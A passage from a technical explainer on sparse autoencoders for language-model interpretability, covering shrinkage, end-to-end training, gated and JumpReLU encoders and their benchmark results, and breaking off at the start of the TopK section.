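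Feature death is also hard to predict. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained two baseline SAEs with 196,608 features each on the same residual stream layer of Google's Gemma 7B language model. The two runs used only slightly different values of λ and the learning rate, but one ended with 3 percent of its features alive and the other with 99.9 percent.

To choose λ, researchers usually train a series of SAEs with different values and plot sparsity against reconstruction quality. A new design counts as an improvement if its whole curve lies above the old design's.

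### What the one-layer study found

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream. A feature's effect on the next-token scores is close to linear in a model this small, so it is easy to check.

Their best-known example is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which this feature is active. That share rises from 25 percent when the feature is barely active to 98 percent when its coefficient is above 5. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron matched the feature, and the most closely correlated one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a matching feature, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

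Simple examples like this one are not typical, so the researchers also tested features chosen at random. One researcher rated 162 features and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which and considering strong and weak responses separately. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means the rater could not even form a guess about the typical neuron. In an automated test, the language model Claude read an explanation of a feature or neuron and judged which tokens it should make more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

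These results made the case for SAEs in 2023, although the explanations fitted large coefficients better than small ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction may be at a slight angle to the correct one, which would show up mainly in small coefficients.

### Measuring sparsity and reconstruction

L0 equals the sum, over all features, of the fraction of tokens on which each is active. An L0 of 50 could come from thousands of rare features or from 50 features that are always on, but the set of active features differs between tokens only in the first case. L0 also counts a coefficient of 0.001 as much as one of 10. Baseline SAEs tend to have many tiny coefficients, which raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction.

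Loss recovered, the usual measure of reconstruction, has this formula:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

Here L_model is the model's ordinary prediction loss, L_SAE is its loss when the reconstruction replaces x, and L_zero is its loss when a vector of zeros replaces x. A perfect reconstruction scores 100 percent and a vector of zeros scores 0. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary recovered 79 percent, and their largest recovered 94.5 percent.

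The percentage of loss recovered depends heavily on how much zeroing the activations raises the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' results for layer 13 of Gemma 7B include two baseline SAEs with an L0 of about 29. The SAE for the residual stream recovered 98.7 percent of the loss and the SAE for the MLP output only 61.2 percent, even though the first raised the model's loss by 0.36 and the second by less than 0.02. Zeroing one MLP output barely affects the model, but zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the model has computed so far and raises the loss from 2.5 to 30, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

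The score can exceed 100 percent. At layer 27, a dictionary for the attention heads' outputs scored 122 percent with an L0 that rounded to zero, so its reconstruction was nearly constant. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that replacing these outputs with their average lowered the model's loss on the text they used, which differed from Gemma's training text. It makes sense to report the raw losses along with the percentage.

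The fraction of variance unexplained avoids running the model at all:

fraction unexplained = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean‖²)

A dictionary that always returned the mean would have an unexplained fraction of 1. Many papers report the explained fraction, which is 1 minus this number. Both measures weight each direction by its variance, so missing a direction with 1 percent of the variance can add only about 1 percentage point to the unexplained fraction, even if the model relies on that direction to choose the next word. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that doubling L0 from 80 to 160 in SAEs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B had little effect on the explained variance but generally brought the model's predictions closer to the original.

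### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes active coefficients too small. To see by how much, take a dictionary with one direction and an input that is exactly that direction at strength 1. If the coefficient is f, the loss is

(1 − f)² + λf

Its derivative is −2(1 − f) + λ, which is zero at

f = 1 − λ/2

With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the coefficient is one half. It is then 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, compared with 1 for the correct coefficient. One feature is active in either case, so the error does not increase sparsity. A longer decoder direction could compensate for the small coefficient, but the column length is fixed.

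If the concept has strength g, the best coefficient is g − λ/2, or zero if g is less than λ/2. The penalty reduces every active coefficient by the same amount, so weak ones shrink proportionally more. At λ = 1, a concept of strength 5 keeps 90 percent of its size, while one of strength 0.6 keeps only 17 percent.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage in trained SAEs with the reconstruction bias γ, the number for which x̂/γ comes closest to x on average:

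γ = (average of ‖x̂‖²) / (average of x̂ · x)

A γ of 0.8 means that the reconstructions are 80 percent of their best length. A reconstruction that points slightly the wrong way should be shorter than its target, so comparing the lengths of x̂ and x directly would be misleading. For example, if x has length 1 and x̂ is 30 degrees off, the error is smallest when x̂ has length 0.87. At that length γ is 1, even though the ratio of lengths is 0.87.

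Their sweep over λ at one site in Gemma 7B, the attention heads' outputs at layer 20, shows the effect on γ along with the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction:

| λ | L0 | Loss recovered | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00009 | 10.8 | 69.0% | 0.715 |
| 0.00005 | 25.1 | 83.0% | 0.786 |
| 0.00003 | 50.3 | 89.5% | 0.841 |
| 0.00002 | 97.3 | 92.5% | 0.878 |
| 0.00001 | 329.7 | 96.6% | 0.895 |

The sparsest dictionary, which would make the simplest graph, also has the worst shrinkage. But γ is one number for the whole dictionary, so coefficients that are too large can cancel out others that are too small. γ can also be 1 when the reconstruction is poor, as in the example at 30 degrees.

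### One bias with two jobs

A ReLU encoder also has trouble with overlapping directions, as in the pentagon of five concepts, and would even if the penalty caused no shrinkage. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.3, and each encoder row points along its own feature's direction. When only the second concept is present, at strength 1, the first feature falsely gets a score of 0.3. A bias of −0.3 brings that score to 0, but it also lowers the first feature's score from 1 to 0.7 when only the first concept is present, at strength 1.

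Multiplying the result by 1/0.7 corrects the coefficient only at strength 1. At strength 2 it gives 2.43, and at strength 0.5 it gives 0.29. The error remains because the bias sets both the point at which the feature switches on and the point from which the encoder measures its strength.

With only two features, training could avoid the problem by tilting the first encoder row until it was perpendicular to the second direction. An overcomplete dictionary has too many directions for this. When the other directions span the whole space, no nonzero row can be perpendicular to all of them, so some false scores remain.

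In a more realistic example, Rajamanoharan and colleagues treat the overlap with many other features as random noise. A concept's score varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when the concept is absent, and around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present. If the feature switches on at 0, it fires on half the inputs that lack the concept. Moving the switch to 1 reduces this to about 16 percent, but also lowers the feature's typical output from 2 to 1 when the concept is present. Later gated and threshold encoders avoid this tradeoff by setting the point where a feature switches on separately from the zero point used to measure its strength.

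### Repairing a trained autoencoder

The simplest way to counter shrinkage is to correct the coefficients after training. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, tried this on SAEs for the residual stream of Pythia-70M, each with 2,048 features. Before the correction, the reconstructions in every layer but the last were on average less than 90 percent as long as the inputs. They froze the encoder, added a scale factor for each feature between the encoder and the decoder, and trained the scale factors and the decoder with no sparsity penalty.

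The squared error fell by about 9 percent on average. The repair also undid 24 percent of the increase in the model's perplexity that the reconstructions had caused. Training only the scale factors and the decoder bias, which leaves every direction unchanged, undid 16 percent. In both cases the same features were active as before, because the encoder had not changed.

Wright and Sharkey had to freeze the encoder because the number of active features rose sharply whenever they fine-tuned any of its parameters. Nothing in the loss kept that number down. With the encoder frozen, fine-tuning cannot remove false firings or change the point at which a feature switches on. It also cannot undo what they call regression dilution, in which noise in a feature's score makes training settle on a smaller coefficient even without a penalty.

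The corrections only partly matched the one-feature derivation. Weaker features needed larger scale factors, as predicted, but frequent features also needed larger ones than rare features of the same strength, which the derivation does not explain. The ratio of lengths used to detect shrinkage is also a problem, because imperfect reconstructions are shorter than their inputs on average even without shrinkage (γ = 1).

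Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how much of the damage such a repair can undo. They froze the directions of a baseline SAE and trained a new scale and shift for each active coefficient. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the performance gap between the baseline and their gated SAE. Most of the remaining gap must come from the directions, which suggests that the L1 penalty had already led the baseline to learn worse ones.

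### Training on the model's output

Squared error rewards an SAE for reconstructing whatever varies most, whether or not the model uses it, and no change to the encoder can fix this. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve the model's predictions instead. They replaced x with x̂, ran the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones. The loss for these end-to-end SAEs was the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, plus the usual L1 penalty. Neither term directly requires x̂ to resemble x.

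That freedom carries a risk. The reconstruction might lead to the right prediction by a route through the later layers that the model does not normally take. As a safeguard, Braun and colleagues trained a third kind of SAE, whose loss also includes the squared error between the original vectors and the altered ones in all later layers. They compared the three kinds on the residual stream before layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, with 46,080 features each, choosing SAEs that raised the model's loss by similar amounts:

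| Training target | L0 | Live features | Increase in model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| x itself | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training on the output cut the number of active features by more than half. Giving the standard SAE a larger dictionary or twice the data did not noticeably narrow the difference, so many of its features must have represented things that matter little to the prediction.

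The worry about different routes was justified. The purely end-to-end SAE left the vectors in later layers much further from the originals than the standard SAE did. Two runs from different random starts also learned quite different features, which means that many different dictionaries can produce the same output. Adding the errors in later layers to the loss largely solved both problems. These errors became about as small as with the standard SAE, and separate runs learned similar features. Automated interpretability scores were no worse than the standard SAE's at equal L0.

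The third kind is the safer of the two end-to-end designs for drawing circuits, because a circuit graph should describe the route the model really takes. But both end-to-end designs give up an independent check. Bricken and colleagues trained only on the vectors, so they could use a feature's effect on the output as evidence that the model used it. Once the output is part of the training target, a good score on the output is much weaker evidence. Braun and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that a dictionary's purpose is to explain the model's performance, so researchers should optimise for that directly.

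End-to-end training also took 2 to 3.5 times as long as standard training in their experiments, and the difference can be much larger when researchers train several SAEs at once. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, gives the example of six SAEs for a middle layer. The KL divergence takes about four times the computation of a single pass through the model. The model also has to run to the end instead of stopping halfway, and the six SAEs can no longer share one set of stored vectors. Together, these changes mean that running the language model can take up to 48 times as much computation.

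Karvonen found that most of the benefit needs only a short final stage. The SAE first trains on squared error in the ordinary way. For the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5 and 10 percent of a typical run, the reconstruction loss becomes

½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

The factor α is the squared error divided by the KL divergence, recalculated for every batch. It makes the two terms the same size, so the total stays on the scale of the original squared error and an existing λ still works. Without α, the two terms differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model and layer.

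This stage removed 20 to 50 percent of the increase in the model's loss. Karvonen compared it with full end-to-end training on Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active for each vector. The short stage did as well or better with 40, 80 or 160 active features and took about half the time, but it did worse with 20.

Other small corrections, such as adding low-rank adjustments to the language model around a fixed SAE, had similar effects, and combining them with the short extra training stage added little. Karvonen concludes that standard training leaves one common error that is easy to correct. That would also explain why so little extra training is enough.

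Although fine-tuning improved predictions, it had mixed effects on how useful the features were. On the SAEBench tests, fine-tuned ReLU SAEs improved at identifying concepts from single features and at changing one attribute of a city, such as its country, without affecting others. They got worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier by deleting features. Karvonen expects circuit analysis to benefit most, because the error nodes account for less of the model's behaviour when the reconstruction is more faithful.

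## The gated encoder

In a baseline SAE, each coefficient indicates both whether a feature is present, by being nonzero, and how much of it there is, by its size. Only the first needs a sparsity penalty, but the L1 penalty also reduces the size of nonzero coefficients, an effect called shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues used separate parts of the encoder to detect features and estimate their size, and penalised only the part that detects them (*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their 2024 paper).

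### The gate and the magnitude path

For an input x, the gated encoder computes

π = W_gate (x − b_dec) + b_gate

gate_i = 1 if π_i is positive, otherwise 0

mag = ReLU(W_mag (x − b_dec) + b_mag)

f_i = gate_i × mag_i

The list π holds one gate score for each feature. If the score is positive, the feature's coefficient equals its magnitude; otherwise, the coefficient is zero. The decoder is the same as in the baseline. The design resembles gated linear units, which are neural network layers in which one linear map scales the output of another.

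Two separate encoder matrices would add a new row and a new bias for every feature, which makes the whole autoencoder about 50 percent larger. To avoid this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues made each row of W_mag a multiple of the matching row of W_gate:

W_mag = exp(r_mag) W_gate

r_mag holds one number per feature, and the exponential keeps every multiplier positive. For each feature, the two paths therefore project the input onto the same direction and differ only in scale and bias. The design adds r_mag and b_mag to the baseline's parameters, or 2M numbers. That is 2 extra parameters per feature, whereas a separate matrix and bias would add 2,049 for vectors with 2,048 entries. Running the trained encoder takes hardly more compute than running a baseline, since both paths use the same matrix product.

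### One linear layer with a jump

With shared weights, the two paths reduce to a single linear layer followed by an unusual activation function. Take one feature, and let s be the dot product of its row in W_gate with the centred input. Writing ρ for exp(r_mag), the gate is open when

s + b_gate > 0

and the score in the magnitude path is

z = ρs + b_mag

Solving the second line for s gives s = (z − b_mag)/ρ. Substituting this into the first line and multiplying by ρ, which is positive, gives

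z > b_mag − ρ b_gate

So the coefficient equals z when z is above both zero and the threshold

θ = b_mag − exp(r_mag) b_gate

and is zero otherwise. This function is known as JumpReLU, a name from earlier work on defending neural networks against adversarial attacks. If θ is zero or negative, it is an ordinary ReLU. If θ is positive, the output stays at zero until z reaches θ and then jumps straight to θ. A gated feature with a positive threshold therefore never has a coefficient between 0 and θ.

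The jump solves the problem that a single bias could not. In the earlier example of two directions with a dot product of 0.3, let b_gate = −0.4, b_mag = 0 and r_mag = 0, so that θ = 0.4. The first feature's coefficient is then correct in all four of these cases:

| Concept present | Score s | ReLU with bias −0.3 | Same, divided by 0.7 | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, strength 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
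| First, strength 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| First, strength 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| First, strength 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 2.43 | 2 |

The gate still misses the first concept at any strength up to 0.4, and it opens falsely when the second concept is stronger than about 1.33. It removes interference only when it is closed. If both concepts are present at strength 1, the gate is open, the score is 1.3, and the coefficient is too large by 0.3.

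The same holds in the earlier example with random noise, where scores average 0 without the concept and 2 with it. With the switch at 1 and the zero point left at 0, the typical output for a present concept stays at 2, and the gate misses only about 2 percent of real occurrences. It still opens on about 16 percent of the inputs without the concept. Each of these false coefficients is larger than 1, whereas a ReLU switching on at 1 would have made most of them small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer this example to build intuition. They never tested it on a real model, and it assumes the concept is present half the time, which is far too often for a typical feature.

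### Training through a step function

The obvious loss would penalise the number of open gates, which is L0 itself. But a gate is a step function with no slope on either side of the step, so gradient descent cannot adjust W_gate or b_gate through it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this loss instead:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (ReLU(π₁) + … + ReLU(π_M)) + ‖x − x̂_aux‖²

where

x̂_aux = W_dec ReLU(π) + b_dec

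The first squared error is the ordinary reconstruction error, computed from the gated coefficients f. It trains the magnitude path and the decoder. The loss does not penalize the size of f.

The L1 penalty acts on the positive gate scores, which have a nonzero slope, unlike the step. By itself, it would push b_gate down until every gate was closed, because the reconstruction error cannot push b_gate back up through the step. The auxiliary error counteracts this by using the positive gate scores as coefficients and measuring how well they rebuild x, so a gate score has to be positive when its feature is useful. This second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its gradients train the gate without changing the dictionary.

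The penalty and the auxiliary error add up to the baseline loss from the previous section, applied to the gate scores with the decoder held fixed. Every gated SAE therefore contains an ordinary ReLU encoder whose outputs the penalty shrinks as usual. This shrinkage does no direct harm, because the gated encoder uses these outputs only to decide which features are active and takes their sizes from the magnitude path.

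In the one-direction example, the best positive gate score for a concept of strength g is g − λ/2, the same as the baseline's coefficient. The penalty doesn't apply to the magnitude path, so its best output is g. The shared weights can produce both values with b_gate = −λ/2, b_mag = 0 and r_mag = 0, which makes the threshold θ = λ/2. With λ = 1, a concept of strength 5 gets a coefficient of 5 instead of the baseline's 4.5, and one of strength 0.6 gets 0.6 instead of 0.1. A concept weaker than 0.5 gets zero from either encoder. In this simple case, λ sets the minimum strength the gated encoder can detect and doesn't change the coefficients of stronger concepts.

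In a real dictionary, the separation is incomplete because the penalty still affects W_gate, and the magnitude path uses the same directions. The decoder is better protected, since only the unpenalised reconstruction error trains its columns. The penalty can influence them only indirectly, by changing which features are active.

Training depends heavily on the auxiliary error. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) extended the gated design to allow negative as well as positive coefficients. When they removed the auxiliary error from their version, loss recovered fell to 27 percent, and 98 percent of the features were dead.

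Computing the auxiliary error requires running the decoder twice, which adds 50 percent to the computation in each training step. Total training time usually grows by much less, according to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, because much of it is spent running the language model or reading stored vectors from disk. To account for the extra computation, they gave the baseline SAEs in their main comparison 50 percent more features. At most sites, the baselines had 196,608 features and the gated SAEs had 131,072. Wider dictionaries reconstruct better, other things being equal, so the gated SAEs had an even larger lead over baselines of the same width.

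### Results on three language models

For the comparison, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs on three models. In GELU-1L, a one-layer model similar to the one that Bricken and colleagues had studied, the SAEs decomposed the MLP hidden activations. At each of five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma 7B, separate SAEs decomposed the MLP output, the residual stream and the attention heads' outputs just before the output matrix. Each SAE trained on 1.2 to 1.6 billion vectors. A single run took from about 7 hours for GELU-1L to about 47 hours for the last Gemma layer.

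For every site they varied λ and plotted loss recovered against L0. At many sites, gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as baselines to recover the same share of the loss. The table compares pairs of SAEs with nearly equal loss recovered, at sites where most features stayed alive in both designs:

| Site | Encoder | L0 | Loss recovered | γ | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
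| Gemma 7B, layer 20, residual stream | Baseline | 27.8 | 97.2% | 0.879 | 88% |
| | Gated | 12.3 | 97.1% | 0.997 | 97% |
| Gemma 7B, layer 20, MLP output | Baseline | 56.8 | 87.2% | 0.894 | 97% |
| | Gated | 24.4 | 87.8% | 1.004 | 99.9% |
| Gemma 7B, layer 20, attention heads | Baseline | 97.3 | 92.5% | 0.878 | 96% |
| | Gated | 55.2 | 92.7% | 0.994 | 98% |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 16, MLP output | Baseline | 79.8 | 78.4% | 0.919 | 99.8% |
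| | Gated | 38.3 | 78.4% | 0.993 | 99% |

Judging by γ, the measure of shrinkage, gated reconstructions have almost exactly the right length, even when the dictionary is very sparse, which is where baselines shrink most. For the attention heads at layer 20 of Gemma 7B, a gated SAE with an L0 of 10.1 recovered 84 percent of the loss with a γ of 0.997. The sparsest baseline in the previous section's table recovered 69 percent with a γ of 0.715.

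Some of the larger gaps are instead due to poorly trained baselines. In the residual stream at layer 27 of Gemma 7B, a baseline with an L0 of 27.6 recovered 47 percent of the loss, and a gated SAE with an L0 of 25.9 recovered 85 percent. But fewer than 2 percent of the baseline's features were alive, compared with 32 percent of the gated SAE's. This comparison therefore gives little information about how well a properly trained baseline would do.

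Gated SAEs outperformed baseline SAEs at every site in Pythia-2.8B, but the Gemma results include an exception among the MLP outputs and residual streams. The exception is probably the MLP output at layer 27, where a baseline SAE with an L0 of 20.5 recovered 95.1 percent of the loss and a gated SAE with an L0 of 20.3 recovered 94.1 percent. Very few features were alive in either SAE.

The curves have no error bars, because repeating so many runs would have taken too much compute, and some of the results with very weak penalties are unreliable. The published tables list four gated SAEs with a negative L0, which is impossible, and one with a γ of 2.56. None of this affects the sparse dictionaries that would be useful for drawing circuits, where the advantage is large and appears at many sites.

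### Rating the features

A sparser and more accurate dictionary could still have features that are harder to understand. To check this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people rate randomly chosen features from both kinds of SAE. Five raters judged 150 features from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma 7B. The raters all had experience with SAE features and were either people who had worked on the paper or their colleagues. They saw the features in random order without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. For each feature, they looked at examples of text that activated it, wrote an explanation if they could find one, and marked whether the feature was interpretable ("yes", "maybe" or "no").

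When these answers were scored as 2, 1 and 0, gated features averaged 0.13 points higher than baseline features, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test of whether gated features were more interpretable gave p = .060, slightly above the usual threshold of .05. Results were similar for the two models, with p = .15 for Pythia and p = .13 for Gemma. Gated features therefore seem about as interpretable as baseline ones, and perhaps slightly more so.

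The results behind the average differed by site. Gated features scored 0.40 points higher for MLP outputs (p = .003), but the difference was 0.05 for attention outputs and −0.07 for the residual stream. The MLP result may be real, but it comes from splitting a small study three ways, and there were signs that the raters applied different standards.

### Where the improvement comes from

A gated SAE differs from a baseline in several ways at once, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues changed one part at a time on GELU-1L.

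Letting the auxiliary error train the decoder made the results worse, which supports the design's premise that the penalty should influence only the parameters that need it. Removing r_mag, so that the two paths could differ only in their biases, reduced performance slightly. Giving the two paths separate weights also made the results slightly worse, even though such an encoder can compute everything the shared version can and more. Sharing the weights therefore saves parameters without reducing quality, at least on this model.

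The most informative test is the scale-and-shift repair from the previous section. The repaired baseline has exactly the form of a gated SAE, with the baseline's own encoder as the gate and the new scale and shift as r_mag and b_mag. Because the repair closed only a small part of the gap, most of the gain must come from training with the gated loss from the start rather than from the form of the encoder.

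A more recent result seems to contradict this. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) kept the decoder of an L1-trained SAE fixed, along with its choice of active features for each input, and searched for the non-negative coefficients with the lowest squared error. This closed 91 percent of the SAE's reconstruction gap and raised the coefficients by nearly a quarter on average. The same search on a TopK SAE, which has no penalty on coefficient size, also reduced the error but left the average coefficient unchanged. This is good evidence that the L1 penalty makes coefficients too small.

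Shrinkage doesn't necessarily explain 91 percent of what a gated SAE gains. The search set every coefficient separately for each input, so it could also correct errors caused by overlap among the active features. The scale-and-shift repair had only two numbers per feature for the whole dataset, and a gated encoder has the same limit. Also, one experiment measured squared error, while the other measured the effect on the model's predictions.

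Rajamanoharan and colleagues discarded the encoders of trained SAEs to assess the quality of the dictionary separately from that of the encoder. They kept the decoders and rebuilt each vector using gradient pursuit, a search that picks features one after another. This search is much more powerful than an SAE's encoder, so its result is a rough upper limit on how well an encoder could do with a given dictionary.

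Gated dictionaries were slightly better at most levels of sparsity, but the best baseline dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, was comparable to the best gated dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20. Baselines trained with a strong penalty had worse dictionaries, even when the search was limited to a few features. When it was limited to 10, for example, a dictionary from a baseline with an L0 of about 100 rebuilt vectors better than one from a baseline trained at an L0 of 10.

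This suggests that L1 training can find good directions, but only when the penalty is too weak to give a sparse encoder. Gated training finds directions of similar quality while keeping few features active. The gated encoder also came closer than the baseline encoder to what the search achieved with the same dictionary, and the scale-and-shift repair did not remove this difference. So the gated SAE seems both to learn a better dictionary at low L0 and to have an encoder that makes better use of it.

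### Anthropic's replication

In June 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team published its own comparison of standard, gated and TopK SAEs, and asked readers to treat it like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Gated and TopK SAEs performed about equally well, and both had clearly lower squared error than the standard SAE at equal L0. The team had spent more effort tuning the standard SAE, so the comparison if anything favoured it.

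Anthropic had a particular reason to check whether a gated SAE's features were still interpretable. Earlier that year, its researchers had replaced the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which levels off for large coefficients. The new penalty improved both L0 and reconstruction but made the features harder to interpret, and the team abandoned it.

The researchers scored 100 features without knowing which SAE each came from. They used five-point scales to rate how consistent each feature's examples were and how complex its meaning was, from a single token up to an idea such as "feelings of togetherness". They found no discernible difference between the designs. They hid each feature's weak activations from the scorers because gated and TopK SAEs have distinctive patterns of weak activations that would have revealed the design. The study therefore did not test whether weak gated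 coefficients are more meaningful than weak baseline ones, although the jump should help weak coefficients most.

An automated test on 200 to 250 features from each of four SAEs gave similar results. A gated SAE scored as well as a standard SAE with a lower L0 and a far higher error. Anthropic cautions that this test may be easier for the newer designs because they have fewer weak activations to predict.

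The designs also differ in how often their features are active. A gated SAE with an L0 of 37 had 4,998 features that were active on more than one token in a thousand, while a standard SAE with an L0 of 38 had 360. The counts of features active on more than one token in a hundred were 8 and 13, respectively. The team also pointed out that a method might lower the error considerably by reducing shrinkage, without improving the directions at all, and that its tests could not show whether this had happened.

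### Limits of the evidence

Halving L0 may overstate the improvement, because the gated encoder's jump removes the tiny coefficients that raise a baseline's L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the weakest coefficients of a trained baseline might close part of the gap. This matters for circuits because anyone drawing a graph would probably discard the nodes with the weakest coefficients anyway.

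"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" also discusses whether the gated encoder is too powerful. A language model's own layers contain no step functions, so an encoder with a jump might pick out distinctions that the model cannot make. A similar concern led Bricken and colleagues to prefer a simple encoder. The gated SAEs did well on text they had not trained on, and their features were readable, which counts against simple overfitting. But neither result shows that the features are variables in the model's computation. The jump also makes it harder to trace a feature's influence with some gradient-based methods.

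The original study used SAEs from three families of fairly small models, and raters judged only whether a person could explain a feature. Rajamanoharan and colleagues accept that being explainable may be only weakly related to how useful a feature is for finding circuits or steering a model.

Dead features can also be a problem. The original loss needs periodic resampling of dead features to train well, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues later found that weighting the penalty by the length of each decoder column made resampling unnecessary. In the 2026 comparison by Wieciech and colleagues, more than 80 percent of the features in one gated SAE for the language model SmolLM3-3B were dead despite resampling. Unlike the original design, their gated SAEs reused the decoder directions as encoder rows, so the result may not apply to the original.

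Their own signed version allows negative coefficients. Ordinary gated coefficients cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs two features to represent opposite concepts such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", even if these lie in opposite directions along one line. In the signed version, a feature's gate opens when its score is far enough from zero on either side, and the coefficient keeps the sign. With half as many features as a plain gated SAE, it explained nearly as much variance, or more, at all six sites tested, and far fewer of its features were dead. But when raters examined the two sides of a feature without knowing which design it came from, they rarely found opposite meanings they could name. The signed version seems to need fewer features mostly because it packs two unrelated directions of activity into one, so it may not suit anyone who wants each node in a graph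 to have one meaning.

The auxiliary error is needed only because gradient descent cannot train a gate through its step function. In July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a way to train the threshold of a JumpReLU directly. Their method needs only one pass through the decoder per training step, and it gave more faithful reconstructions than gated SAEs at equal L0 on Gemma 2 9B.

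## Thresholds, TopK and the designs now in use

A gated encoder with shared weights computes a JumpReLU, but its loss sets the thresholds indirectly, through an L1 penalty on the gate scores and a second reconstruction. Later designs control more directly which features are active. Most keep the linear scores and linear decoder and change only the rule for selecting features.

To compare the rules, suppose an encoder gives five features the scores in the first row below, on two different tokens. The other rows show the coefficients that each rule produces from them:

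| Selection rule | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| None (the scores) | 3.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4, −0.5 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.4 |
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.6, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.0, 0, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

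ReLU keeps every positive score. JumpReLU compares each score with that feature's own threshold, so it can drop a score of 1.2 and keep one of 0.8. TopK keeps the two largest scores on each token, including a 0.3 on the second token. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the ten scores across both tokens, which leaves three active features on the first token and one on the second. In practice the scores would also differ, because each design trains its encoder differently.

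### JumpReLU: learning the threshold

A JumpReLU SAE learns the threshold θ_i for each feature's score z_i directly. For one input, its loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

An active feature costs λ whether its coefficient is 1 or 100, so the penalty gives the encoder no reason to shrink coefficients.

Like the step in the gated encoder, this loss gives gradient descent no slope with respect to θ. Over the whole dataset, however, some scores lie close to any threshold, so the average loss changes smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived its slope:

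slope = (average of I_i where z_i = θ_i, minus λ) × p_i(θ_i)

I_i = 2θ_i d_i · (x − x̂)

Here d_i is the feature's decoder direction, and p_i(θ_i) is the density of its scores at the threshold. Raising the threshold slightly switches the feature off on inputs whose scores were just above it. For each of these inputs, the penalty falls by λ and the squared error rises by I_i. If the added error is larger than λ on average, the slope is positive and training lowers the threshold.

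In the earlier example with one direction, leaving out a concept of strength g adds g² to the error, while keeping it adds a penalty of λ. The best threshold is therefore √λ, and any concept above it gets exactly the right coefficient. With λ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5, the same as the gated encoder's threshold with λ = 1.

Almost no input has a score exactly at the threshold, so the training procedure uses those within a small window around it. A narrow window makes the gradient estimates noisy because it contains few inputs, while a wide one makes them biased. Rajamanoharan and colleagues settled on a width of 0.001 for normalised data. The SAE computes coefficients with the true step, but training uses a straight-through estimator, which replaces the step with a steep slope inside the window when computing gradients. Only the thresholds receive a gradient from the penalty, so the encoder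 and decoder weights learn from the reconstruction error alone.

The same trick works with other penalties. One version penalises the squared relative difference between L0 and a chosen target, so researchers don't have to search for a suitable λ.

In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. They trained SAEs with 131,072 features each on 8 billion tokens, covering the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs at three layers. JumpReLU outperformed the gated SAEs, and at equal L0 it kept the model's loss as low as TopK did, and often slightly lower. Five raters who judged 405 features found the three designs similarly interpretable.

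JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had more features that were active on over 10 percent of tokens than gated SAEs had, and such features tend to be harder to interpret. They never exceeded 0.06 percent of the dictionary, but that allows up to 78 of them, and 78 would account for at least 7 active features on an average token. Since the SAEs in this comparison all had an L0 below 100, these few features could take up a noticeable part of every circuit graph. Rajamanoharan and colleagues think it plausible that gated SAEs are already close to the best possible trade-off for a dictionary without such features. If so, some of JumpReLU's advantage comes from using them.

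### TopK: fixing the number of active features

A TopK SAE needs neither a penalty nor a threshold. It computes

f = TopK(W_enc (x − b_dec))

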